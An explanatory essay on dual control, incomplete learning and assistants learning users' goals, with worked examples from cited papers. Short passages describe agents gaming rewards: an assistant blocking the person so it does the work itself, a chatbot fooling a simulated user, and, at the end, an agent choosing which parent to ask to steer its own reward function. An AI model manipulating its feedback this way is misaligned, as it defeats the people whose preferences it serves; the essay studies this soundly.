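Suppose an assistant chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The familiar option always gives 6 points. The other option, which the assistant has never tried, gives either 10 points every time or 0 every time, with equal odds. Its average is 5, so an assistant that treats 5 as the true value picks the familiar option in every round and earns 60 points. But trying the other option in the first round would reveal its true value. If it gives 10, the assistant would keep choosing it and earn 100. If it gives 0, the assistant would switch to the familiar option for the other nine rounds and earn 54. Trying the unfamiliar option first therefore earns 77 points on average.

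A fixed-belief policy also earns only 60. It accounts for both possible payoffs, but they still average 5, and it assigns no value to the information gained by trying the uncertain action. Both policies keep an estimate of 5, which is certain to be wrong, because neither takes the action that would correct it. This is incomplete learning, or settling permanently on a wrong estimate because one's own actions no longer produce evidence against it.

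With ten rounds left, trying the untried option once raises the average payoff as long as the chance that it yields 10 is above 13%.

### How an estimate can confirm itself

In that example, the assistant learns nothing because it avoids the unknown option. A decision maker can also act on an unknown system in every period, observe every result, and still learn nothing. Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* (a 1996 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) describes someone who sets x and wants to keep an outcome y at zero. The outcome y is either 4 − x or x − 1, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best choice of x is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

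When the two formulas are equally likely, the midpoint, 2.5, gives the lowest average squared miss. But 2.5 is also the only choice at which both formulas predict the same y, 1.5, so the result fits them equally well and the odds stay even. The decision maker then picks 2.5 again and keeps missing the target by 1.5 on average.

Choosing 4 instead would raise the expected squared miss for one period from 2.25 to 4.5, not counting noise. But the formulas would then predict 0 and 3, which are three standard deviations apart, so one observation would nearly settle which formula is correct, and later misses would be close to zero. Wieland found that the optimal policy avoids 2.5 and jumps from one side of it to the other as the probability that a given formula is correct passes 50%.

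The decision maker can get stuck even if it doesn't start at even odds. In one simulated run, it initially gave the true formula, 4 − x, a probability of 0.1. Under the policy that ignored the value of learning, its beliefs moved to even odds and stayed there. With the same random shocks, the optimal policy led it to the true formula.

Wieland uses results by Kiefer and Nyarko to describe these resting points. At such a point, new observations leave the belief unchanged, the chosen action is the best one for a single period given that belief, and the decision maker correctly predicts the action's average result. The last property makes the error hard to notice, because anyone who compared the forecasts with the results would find the forecasts accurate.

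Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show how often a certainty-equivalent policy can stop learning. Their controller chooses x and observes θx plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The right action is θ − 1, so the controller estimates θ from all the data so far and subtracts 1. The true θ is 2.5, which makes the right action 1.5. But in 20% of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 and was still there after 30,000 periods. An estimate of 1 leads to an action of 0, and the observation is then pure noise, with no information about θ.

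After the first period, each of the controller's actions equals the previous one multiplied by 1 + e/J, where e is the gap between the observation and its prediction, and J is the sum of the squares of all actions so far. Once J is large enough that e/J is usually small, chance gaps shrink the action on balance, because multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original. As the action shrinks, θx becomes small compared with the noise, so the data are less and less able to push the estimate back towards 2.5.

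Keskin and Zeevi prove that only two outcomes are possible in this model. If J grows without limit, the estimate converges to the true value, and if J stays finite, the estimate converges to 1. Both outcomes have positive probability. But if θ were known from the start to be at least 1.5, the estimate would always converge to the true value, because the controller's actions would never fall below 0.5.

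Repeated least-squares estimates do not always converge to the truth. Keskin and Zeevi recount that Anderson and Taylor conjectured that they would, after running simulations in 1976 in which the estimates seemed to converge. Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982 with a case in which the actions can settle at the edge of the permitted range. The limits on the actions might have explained that failure, but it also occurs in Keskin and Zeevi's model, which has no such limits. There, a self-confirming estimate is enough to cause it.

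Learning can stop even when the true θ changes over time. When Keskin and Zeevi let it move back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20% of runs still got stuck at 1. They prove that a controller can avoid this without deliberate experiments by basing its estimate on a suitably chosen window of recent data.

### Planning over beliefs

The alternative is dual control. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) credits the term to the engineer Feldbaum, who introduced it in 1960–61, and treats dual control as the same idea as Bayesian reinforcement learning. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises his observation that a controller of an uncertain process must both direct it towards the goal and probe it to find out how it works.

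A planner can do both by treating its own belief as part of the state of the world. Each action then produces a reward now and a set of possible beliefs afterwards, each with a known probability. If V(belief) is the most the planner can expect to earn from that belief onwards, then

V(belief) = the highest value, over all actions, of (expected reward now + average of V(next belief)).

Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards from the last round. In the ten-round example, the calculation starts as follows for an assistant that hasn't yet tried the unknown option.

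| Rounds left | Familiar option now, best plan afterwards | Unknown option now, best plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 |
| 10 | 75 | 77 |

In the last round, new information has no use, so the assistant should choose the familiar option. With two or more rounds left, it should try the unknown option immediately, because each round of delay loses 2 on average. The planner doesn't need a separate bonus for curiosity, because the equation already counts the better choices that trying an option allows later.

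Wang and colleagues show how the belief changes in their model of a controller that chooses u and observes θu plus noise. With a bell-shaped belief and a noise variance of 1, two numbers describe the whole belief, its mean m and its variance P. After one observation the variance is

P / (1 + Pu²).

Starting from P = 1, an action of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an action of 1 halves it, and an action of 3 cuts it to 0.1. The controller can calculate these variances before acting. It can't predict where the mean will move, but the new mean's variance around the old one equals the reduction in P. A more informative action therefore makes the future estimate harder to predict now, which is useful because the controller can adapt its next action to that estimate.

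Even in this small model, the equation's solution generally can't be written as a formula, and proving that an optimal policy exists takes some work. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) write in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* that earlier theory assumed bounded losses and a limited range of actions. They drop both restrictions, but for a substitute model in which the random surprises take values from a countable list instead of following a bell curve.

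The planner can solve the equation numerically when a few numbers describe the belief, by dividing the range of each number into a grid and solving at every combination. Wieland's main problem has an unknown intercept and an unknown slope, so the belief has five numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. For the simplest payoffs, Wieland reduced these to four, but the solution still required a grid of about 1.9 million points and almost two days on a 1990s workstation. A version that needed all five numbers took 15 days.

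Faster computers don't remove the difficulty, because each extra number multiplies the size of the grid. A bell-shaped belief about ten unknown quantities has 65 means, variances and covariances, and a grid with only ten values for each would have 10⁶⁵ points. A coarser grid is less accurate. In *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020), dynamic programming did as well as an alternative method on problems with one or two dimensions. With three, the grid had to be so coarse that the average cost was 43.0, compared with 35.3 for the alternative.

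### Caution and probing

Exact solutions are rarely available, so engineers looked for approximations that keep the main features of the optimal policy. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) derives one by planning a likely path and then accounting for small deviations from it. It divides the approximate loss from an action into three parts.

The deterministic part is what the cost would be if the current estimates were correct and there were no noise. The caution part is the cost added by present uncertainty and future disturbances. The action can't reduce these, but it affects how much they add to the cost. Brainard's heater had a cost of this type, because uncertainty about the heater's strength had a larger effect at higher settings. The probing part is the cost added by the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. An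 action can reduce this cost by producing better information.

The two stochastic parts, the caution cost and the probing cost, can favor opposite changes to the action. In the first of Bar-Shalom and Tse's seven test cases, the certainty-equivalent action is 2.53. Larger actions raise the caution cost and lower the probing cost, but the caution cost changes faster, so the sum of all three parts is lowest at a smaller action, 1.33.

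The test system has two periods. Its state x starts at 0, and a constant c pushes it away from there. In each period x changes to ax + bu + c plus noise, where u is the controller's action. The penalty is half the weighted sum of the squared states and squared actions. The values of a and c are known, but b, the strength of the controller's actions, is uncertain, with a variance of 0.5 in every case. Bar-Shalom and Tse averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each first action they tested, and searched for the action with the lowest average penalty. They could calculate the second action exactly, because no later action can use what is learned from it.

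This table gives the average cost of each method, with its first action in brackets.

| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Fixed-belief | Approximate dual control | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 (2.53) | 17.24 (1.71) | 17.35 (1.33) | 17.23 (1.63) |
| II | 17.18 (5.30) | 12.53 (2.69) | 12.65 (2.00) | 12.50 (2.46) |
| III | 18.47 (5.30) | 14.55 (2.69) | 15.07 (2.04) | 14.54 (2.85) |
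| IV | 24.10 (0) | 24.10 (0) | 18.70 (2.40) | 17.60 (1.67) |
| V | 2.11 (1.51) | 1.89 (0.77) | 1.93 (0.58) | 1.88 (0.89) |
| VI | 1.56 (1.25) | 1.41 (0.62) | 1.42 (0.55) | 1.41 (0.70) |
| VII | 0.66 (0.34) | 0.63 (0.49) | 0.68 (0.08) | 0.61 (0.85) |

Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution dominates probing in every case except IV. That fits Cases I, II, III, V and VI, where the best first action is smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. In those cases, the fixed-belief policy, which is cautious but never probes, has a loss at most about half a percent higher than the best action's.

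Case VII fits less well, because the best first action there is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent one. The objective in that case ignores the state after the first period, and only a quarter of any early miss carries over to the end, so a large first action does little harm. The best first action is also larger than the fixed-belief action in Cases III, V and VI, which suggests some probing is worthwhile even where caution has the larger effect.

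The approximate dual controller beat the fixed-belief policy only in Case IV, and in Case VII it did worse than certainty equivalence. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the fixed-belief policy's good results partly to the short horizon, which leaves only one later decision to improve, and partly to what they call accidental learning. In every case but IV, the controller has some reason to act in the first period, and the result gives information about b even if the action wasn't chosen for that purpose.

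### When an assistant can't tell which way to help

In Case IV the mean of b is zero, so an action is equally likely to push the state in either direction. On average it has no effect, but it takes effort and makes the result more variable, so both the certainty-equivalent and the fixed-belief policy do nothing. The constant push then carries the state to about 3.5 after one period and 5.95 after two, which accounts for most of the cost of 24.10.

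The best first action, 1.67, raises the expected cost of the first period by about 1. But observing its result reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the controller can push in the right direction in the second period, which lowers that period's expected cost by about 7.5. An action of −1.67 would work equally well, because the first action only needs to cause a large enough movement, in either direction, to stand out from the noise.

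A controller can also probe too much. The approximate dual controller's first action of 2.40 doubles the extra cost of the first period to about 2, but reduces the variance only a little further, to about 0.03. Its total cost of 18.70 is still much lower than the cost of doing nothing.

An assistant can face the same problem when it is unsure what a user wants. Suppose a user is unhappy with the length of the assistant's summaries, and the assistant thinks they are equally likely to want longer or shorter ones. If a change in the wrong direction would annoy the user more than an equal change in the right direction would please them, either change is worse on average than no change, so the fixed-belief policy leaves the summaries as they are. The user stays unhappy, although their reaction to one noticeable change in either direction would show the assistant which they prefer. Asking the user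 could provide the same information without the risk of making a summary worse.

*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* contains a similar example, in which the controller initially considers two hypotheses equally likely. Its actions have opposite effects under the two hypotheses, so the expected effect of every action is zero. A controller that learned only passively would neither act nor learn for all ten units of time. In the simulations, a dual controller identified the correct hypothesis after about two units, or after one unit when it could observe two affected quantities.

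Exact balance, as in these examples, is rare, but a near balance can also hinder learning. If the average effect is slightly above zero, a cautious policy makes a very small change, and its result may be indistinguishable from noise.

### When random noise is enough

A controller that follows its best estimate can avoid getting stuck by adding small random variations to its actions, without planning over beliefs. In linear-quadratic control, where the state changes linearly and the objective is quadratic, this method is close to the best possible in the long run.

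A controller needs to vary its actions somewhat because, if it follows one rule exactly, its data can fit more than one system. Suppose the state y changes to ay + bu plus noise, where u is the controller's action, and the goal is to minimize the long-run average of y² + u². If a and b are both 1, the best rule is u = −0.62y, and the next state is 0.38y plus noise. If a is 1.62 and b is 2, the same rule also gives 0.38y plus noise. A controller that follows this rule exactly can't distinguish the two systems, however long it runs. But the best rule for the second system is u = −0.70y, and using −0.62y there makes the long-run average about 3% higher.

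Random variations in u reveal b and so separate the systems. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, work out how much variation to add. Leaving out constants, variations with variance s² cost Ts² over T periods. They also shrink the squared error in the estimates to about 1/(Ts²), and since the loss from a wrong estimate is proportional to its squared error, that loss adds up to about 1/s² over T periods. The total is

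Ts² + 1/s²,

which is lowest when s² = 1/√T. For 10,000 periods, the best variance is 0.01 and the total is 200. Variations with ten times that variance, or a tenth of it, would give a total of 1,010.

The extra cost therefore grows with the square root of the running time. Running the system 100 times as long raises the total only tenfold, so the extra cost per period falls to a tenth. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no method can achieve a better rate, disproving a conjecture that the extra cost could grow as slowly as the logarithm of the running time. A more sophisticated method might still reduce the extra cost by a constant factor. Mania and colleagues had already shown that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves the square-root rate, but under stronger assumptions about the system and with a bound that grows faster with the system's size.

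This result makes a strong case for simple methods in such systems, but Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm needs an initial period to gather data and a controller that already keeps the system stable. The guarantee also concerns long runs, whereas Case IV had only two periods.

It also depends on every small variation doing little harm and providing useful information, which may not be true of choices among separate options. Simchowitz and Foster cite results showing that in problems with separate states and actions, the time simple random exploration needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a reward appears only after ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time, random choices find it about once in 1,024 attempts.

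In the ten-round example, an assistant that tries the unknown option with a probability of 10% in each round, until it has tried it once, earns about 66 on average. That is better than the 60 from never trying it, but well below the 77 from trying it in the first round. An assistant that explores at random often tries the option late, when few rounds are left to use the result, or never tries it.

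### How much experimentation is worth

Economists have estimated the value of deliberate experiments for problems such as setting interest rates or prices. *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty* (Prescott, 1972) analysed a decision maker who knows everything about a simple linear relationship except its slope. Prescott found that experimentation becomes important when uncertainty about the slope is large. According to Wieland, Prescott's optimal policy differed little from one without experiments unless the estimate of the slope was statistically insignificant.

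Wieland found much larger effects when both the intercept and the slope were unknown. If only the slope is unknown, the decision maker can learn about it from any action except zero. But when both are unknown, repeating any single action shows only the average outcome of that action, not how the outcome would change under a different one. Many wrong beliefs can then lead to actions whose results seem to confirm them.

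Wieland simulated 1,000 runs from the same starting belief and counted those in which the action was still more than 1 away from the correct one. The passive policy in this table chooses the best action for the current period and then updates its belief.

| Policy | Off by more than 1 after 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, actions free | 11% | 2.3% |
| Optimal, actions free, discount factor 0.95 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
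| Passive, actions costly | 38% | 25.4% |
| Optimal, actions costly, discount factor 0.75 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

When actions carried no penalty, most of the passive runs that had wrong beliefs after 20 periods had recovered by period 40. In one run, the passive decision maker barely changed its beliefs for almost 40 periods, then took a few informative actions and quickly found the truth. When large actions were penalized, recovery was much slower, because the penalty kept actions close together and created more self-confirming beliefs.

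With free actions and a discount factor of 0.95, optimal experimentation reduced the average discounted loss by 31%, from 63.2 to 43.7. This figure comes from one starting belief and one true system, although Wieland reports similar patterns for a wide range of reasonable values. The simulated decision maker also knows that the relationship is linear and how noisy it is, which a central bank or an assistant usually wouldn't know.

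Which policy does better also depends on the stakes. In the system where Norman found that the fixed-belief policy beat approximate dual control, raising the final target from 10 to 1,000 reversed the result. Dual control then had an average loss of 2,737 over 20 runs, compared with 10,225 for the fixed-belief policy. With the higher target, a mistake in the first period was small compared with the benefit of hitting the final target.

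### Why the best learner may still stop too soon

Dual control doesn't guarantee that the controller will discover the truth. In 1974, Rothschild studied a decision maker that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs and discounts later rewards, and showed that even the optimal policy can settle permanently on the worse option. Keskin and Zeevi credit him with the term "incomplete learning".

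A variation on the ten-round example shows why. Suppose the familiar option still pays 6, but the game never ends and the discount factor is 0.9. The unknown option now pays either 10 or 0 each time. It pays 10 with probability 0.8 if it is good, for an average of 8, and with probability 0.2 if it is bad, for an average of 2. The assistant initially considers good and bad equally likely.

The optimal policy starts by trying the unknown option. If the first try yields no reward, the probability that the option is good falls to 20%, and after a second failure it falls to 5.9%. Another try then can't be worthwhile, because even one certain to reveal the truth would raise the expected total only if the probability were above one sixth. The assistant therefore returns to the familiar option and gets no more evidence. A good option fails twice in a row 4% of the time, so the optimal policy abandons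 a good option at least 4% of the time.

Giving up is the right decision here because further tries would lose more on average than they gain. No other policy could earn more on average from the same starting belief, whereas the certainty-equivalent assistant in the ten-round example missed out on 17 points on average by never trying the unknown option. A more patient assistant would be less likely to miss a good option. With a discount factor of 0.99, another try stops being worthwhile when the probability that the option is good falls to about 2%, rather than one sixth, and the optimal policy gives up after at most three failures at the start. A good option fails three times in a row 0.8% of the time.

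## Do assistants that ask or explore do better in experiments?

Exact planning over beliefs is infeasible for most real tasks, so in practice assistants use shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts never have the assistant act just to gain information, and whether that matters depends on how much it learns without such actions.

### Expecting to be told

Javdani and colleagues used a common shortcut, called QMDP or hindsight optimisation, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Let Q_g(a) be the total reward from taking action a now and then acting perfectly for goal g. The planner picks the action with the highest average,

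Q(a) = Σ_g p(g) Q_g(a),

where p(g) is the current probability of goal g. Each Q_g comes from an ordinary planning problem with a known goal, so the calculation is fairly cheap.

In the ten-round example, the familiar option gives a reward of 6 and the untried one gives 10 or 0 with equal odds. A QMDP planner assumes it will know the untried option's true reward from the second round on, so it expects to average 8 in each of the nine later rounds. It therefore values the familiar option at 6 + 72 = 78 and the untried one at 5 + 72 = 77, and picks the familiar one. Nobody then reveals the true reward, but the planner makes the same assumption in every round and keeps picking the familiar option. It earns 60 in total, compared with an average of 77 from trying the unknown option first. The planner does value information, but it never gives up any reward to get it because it expects to learn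 the same thing whichever option it picks.

If someone did announce the payoff after the first round, the planner would be exactly right and would earn 78 on average. Shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot with a joystick and the robot adds its own help, is close to this case because each joystick movement is evidence about which object the person wants.

Javdani and colleagues compared their QMDP planner with an earlier kind of system that helps towards a single predicted goal. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot pick up a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each system. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with the planner, which helped towards all the likely goals at once. But they tended to prefer the single-goal system. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the single-goal system) to 7 (prefer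 the planner), although with ten people this could be chance. One participant complained that the planner seemed to have a mind of its own.

People who liked the planner let the robot do most of the moving and made small corrections. Others often steered against it. One of them opposed movements that the robot would have made even if it had known the goal. This suggests that the robot's cost function did not match how the person wanted the job done, which asking about the goal would not have fixed.

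*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) extended the method to people and robots working side by side, and reported less idle time and fewer collisions than with methods that predict a goal before acting. No system in these comparisons asked questions or acted to test what the user wanted. The results support planning over the whole belief about the user's goal instead of a single predicted goal, and show that an assistant can do this well without seeking information when the user supplies it anyway.

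### Probing another driver

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) simulates a robot car trying to overtake a car with a human driver. The robot doesn't know which lane the driver prefers, or how attentive and willing to make room the driver is, and the driver has no reason to keep it informed.

Hu and Fisac's planner builds a tree of possible futures. In the first few steps, each branch includes the driver's reaction and the belief the robot would then hold, so the value of a manoeuvre that provokes a revealing reaction includes the benefit of the better choices that follow. The later steps leave out further learning because the tree grows exponentially. They compared this planner with a certainty-equivalent planner, a fixed-belief planner, a game-theoretic planner that infers the driver's strategy, and a planner with an explicit bonus for reducing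 uncertainty.

Each planner ran in 100 simulations at each setting. The planners that probed achieved a better trade-off between driving cost and collisions than those that didn't. The tree planner crashed in fewer than 15% of runs even at its least cautious setting. The planner with the bonus, which rewards information whether or not the robot can use it, also had few collisions, but its driving was consistently less efficient, even after tuning.

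In one run, the tree planner approached along the middle of the road, which revealed the driver's lane preference and left room to escape. When the preference switched after six seconds, the robot turned sharply and avoided a crash. All the planners that didn't probe collided. In another run, the tree planner overtook within six seconds, while the game-theoretic planner was still stuck behind the other car after ten and had not inferred that the driver would have made room.

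The simulated drivers followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, so the test doesn't show how well probing works on drivers who behave differently. The planner was also slow. It needed about 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step, compared with 0.18 seconds for the fixed-belief planner, and it needed about 4 seconds when three people were on the road.

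### Building houses in Minecraft

Research on assistance games had meanwhile given theoretical reasons to prefer assistants that learn while they act. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) credit Shah and colleagues with showing in 2020 that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

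*AssistanceZero* tested the idea on a much larger problem. In the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, but only the person can see the plan. An action earns 1 point if it brings the structure one step closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes it one step further away. Ignoring later effects, placing a block is therefore worthwhile if the assistant is more than 50% sure that it's correct. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

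The assistant can't ask questions in words. It learns from what the person builds and from seeing the person undo its mistakes. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several changes, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, it built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

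Their new method treats predicting the goal and choosing actions as separate tasks. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block in each cell, predicts the person's next action, and suggests actions for the assistant and estimates their long-term value. A search simulates possible sequences of actions by both players. After each simulated human action, the network updates its block probabilities and the search averages the reward over them, so the assistant plans for its beliefs to change. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Turning off the search after training made no difference, because the network had learned to choose the actions that the search would pick.

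Training required a simulated person, and the results depended on how that person was simulated. Models that acted to maximise reward built far more efficiently than real people. One had finished 96% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with such models did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best results came from a model that imitated recorded players and also planned ahead, which had finished 44% after five minutes.

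The researchers compared three ways of training an assistant with this more realistic simulated person. The first trains the assistant to predict what a person would do next and to act when it is confident, much like code-completion software. The second starts with that assistant and then trains it to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
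|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers: the imitating assistant, the new assistant and a human expert. The order varied, and they didn't know which helper was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the new assistant 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

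These large differences are between whole training methods. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, while the new one practised on many simulated houses. None of the other assistants combined the new assistant's goal predictor with a planner that ignores future learning, such as QMDP. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can act usefully while very unsure of the goal, but not how much of the benefit comes from accounting for future learning when planning.

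### Why a chatbot may prefer to guess

*AssistanceZero* argues that the usual way of training chatbots discourages clarifying questions. In RLHF, people typically compare two versions of a single response, so they judge a question before it has had any benefit. In the holiday example, a rater who sees only one message compares a plan worth 6 on average with a question worth 0 so far, even though the question is worth 10 − c over two messages.

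As a remedy, the paper proposes turning the conversation into an assistance game, which the researchers leave to future work. One language model would play a user with a task that takes several messages to explain, the chatbot would try to help, and another model would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. A coding assistant could instead be scored with tests that the simulated user can't see. Because the reward would come at the end, a question would raise the chatbot's score only if it was useful. The judge would also know the true task, so the chatbot would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user.

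*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, by contrast, has the assistant estimate how much an answer would be worth before asking. Both approaches are limited by their use of simulated users to train the assistant or plan its questions. The assistant learns when questions help those users, but real people may be less patient or harder to understand.

### Treating an action as a message

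People can sometimes show an assistant what they want through actions they had to take anyway. Lazarski and Fisac study a small building task that starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds a block, then the robot adds one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

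A conventional robot assumes that the person acts only to get the job done. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape could equally well start at the side or on top. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot is sure they want the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it whenever b is below one third, however rational the robot believes them to be.

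Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons one level further. It assumes the person knows how a conventional robot would react and chooses each action partly for its effect on the robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put the first block on top to make that clear, so a first block at the side must mean the wide shape. The robot becomes certain after one action, whatever its initial belief.

This single round of reasoning provably gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game if each goal has its own identifying actions and using them leaves the person no worse off. Checking these conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, and the test involved no real people.

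The result depends on people choosing actions that signal which shape they want. With b = 0.2, the conventional robot earns 1.6 on average with any sensible partner. The new robot earns 2 with people who signal, but only 1.2 with people who ignore the robot and pick at random between equally good placements, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. So it does better on average only if more than half of people signal. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers objected to this kind of sensitivity. They reply that their robot responds more to people's actions, which gives people more control over the outcome. In this example, everyone can get the shape they want.

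### Learning a shared code

If signals have no obvious meaning, the person and the assistant can learn a meaning for them over many rounds. In each round of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

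Finding a good code is difficult because there are so many possible codes. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, ways to assign a human action to each preference and a response to each action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that adding responses to a code has diminishing returns, which lets an efficient algorithm find a good code without trying them all.

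They prove that over T rounds the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned, minus a loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with an agreed way of translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the loss grows only as √T. Cutting the loss per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without this agreement and about 100 times as many with it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false.

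A guarantee of 63% can be weak. In the holiday example, a user who could signal would get 10, so the guarantee is 6.3 before subtracting the loss, while always booking the sea earns 6. The model also makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after each round, which in practice means that the user accurately reports how well things went. The second is that the person also follows an algorithm, which works out a good joint code and changes it rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. The person's algorithm is more specialised than the assistant's, which can be any of a broad class of standard learning methods.

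### What questions and trials cost

Real answers are less reliable than the ones in the holiday example. Suppose the user's answer is correct with probability q. Asking and then following the answer is worth 10q − c, while booking the sea without asking is worth 6. At q = 0.8, the answer adds 2 before subtracting c, half as much as a reliable answer would. At q = 0.6 or below, it adds nothing, because the assistant would do at least as well by booking the sea even if the user said "mountains".

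At q = 0.8, asking a second time helps only if the first answer was "mountains". After "sea", a contradictory answer would return the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which wouldn't change the plan. After "mountains", a second answer raises the expected reward from 7.3 to 8, so asking again is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than about 0.7. This assumes that the errors are independent, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time may well misunderstand it again.

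Answers may also change because the user is still learning what they like. According to the LessWrong post *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of that paper's main contributions is the result that an assistant should model the user's learning in such cases. An assistant that treats early answers as noisy reports of a settled preference gives them too much weight.

Acting first and accepting correction can take less of the user's attention than asking, because the user has to respond only when the assistant makes a mistake. Suppose answering a question takes one unit of attention and correcting a mistake takes d units. If the assistant is 60% sure of its plan, acting first takes 0.4d units on average, so it is better than asking when d is below 2.5. If the assistant is 95% sure, the limit rises to 20. The Minecraft assistant acted first and accepted correction, and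 its mistakes were easy to fix because a player could break a misplaced block in one action.

The comparison reverses when mistakes are hard to notice or undo. Hu and Fisac's car learned about another driver by moving close to them, and that driver shared the risk without agreeing to it. A planner that underweights harm to others will probe too much, even if it values information correctly.

The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) doesn't estimate people's goals, so it avoids the problem of interpreting them. It tries to increase how much a person's actions influence what happens later, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way. The method outperformed earlier ones of this kind in simple test worlds and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that more influence guarantees a higher minimum average reward over long horizons,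 but the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. If the assistant has evidence that a few goals are much more likely, this method ignores it.

### Steering the answers

An assistant that chooses its questions may be able to determine the answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. Whatever that parent says becomes the child's reward function. A banker gets a reward of 10 and a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick the easier reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

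The researchers trained software agents on a version of this problem in a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives both careers equal weight. The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it visits. The other agent uses what the mother would say if asked as its reward function, and the researchers scored both agents by that function.

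| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

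In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because "banker" becomes its reward function only once it hears her answer. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the second case, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, even though he disagrees with the mother half the time.

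Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if what the agent should want depends only on facts about the world that its actions don't affect. Let μ be a possible world and h everything the agent has done and seen. The condition is that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where P(R | μ), the probability of reward function R in world μ, is fixed in advance. The agent's actions can reveal which world it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right there. The fourth case meets the condition, because the parents agree and asking either one reveals the same fact.

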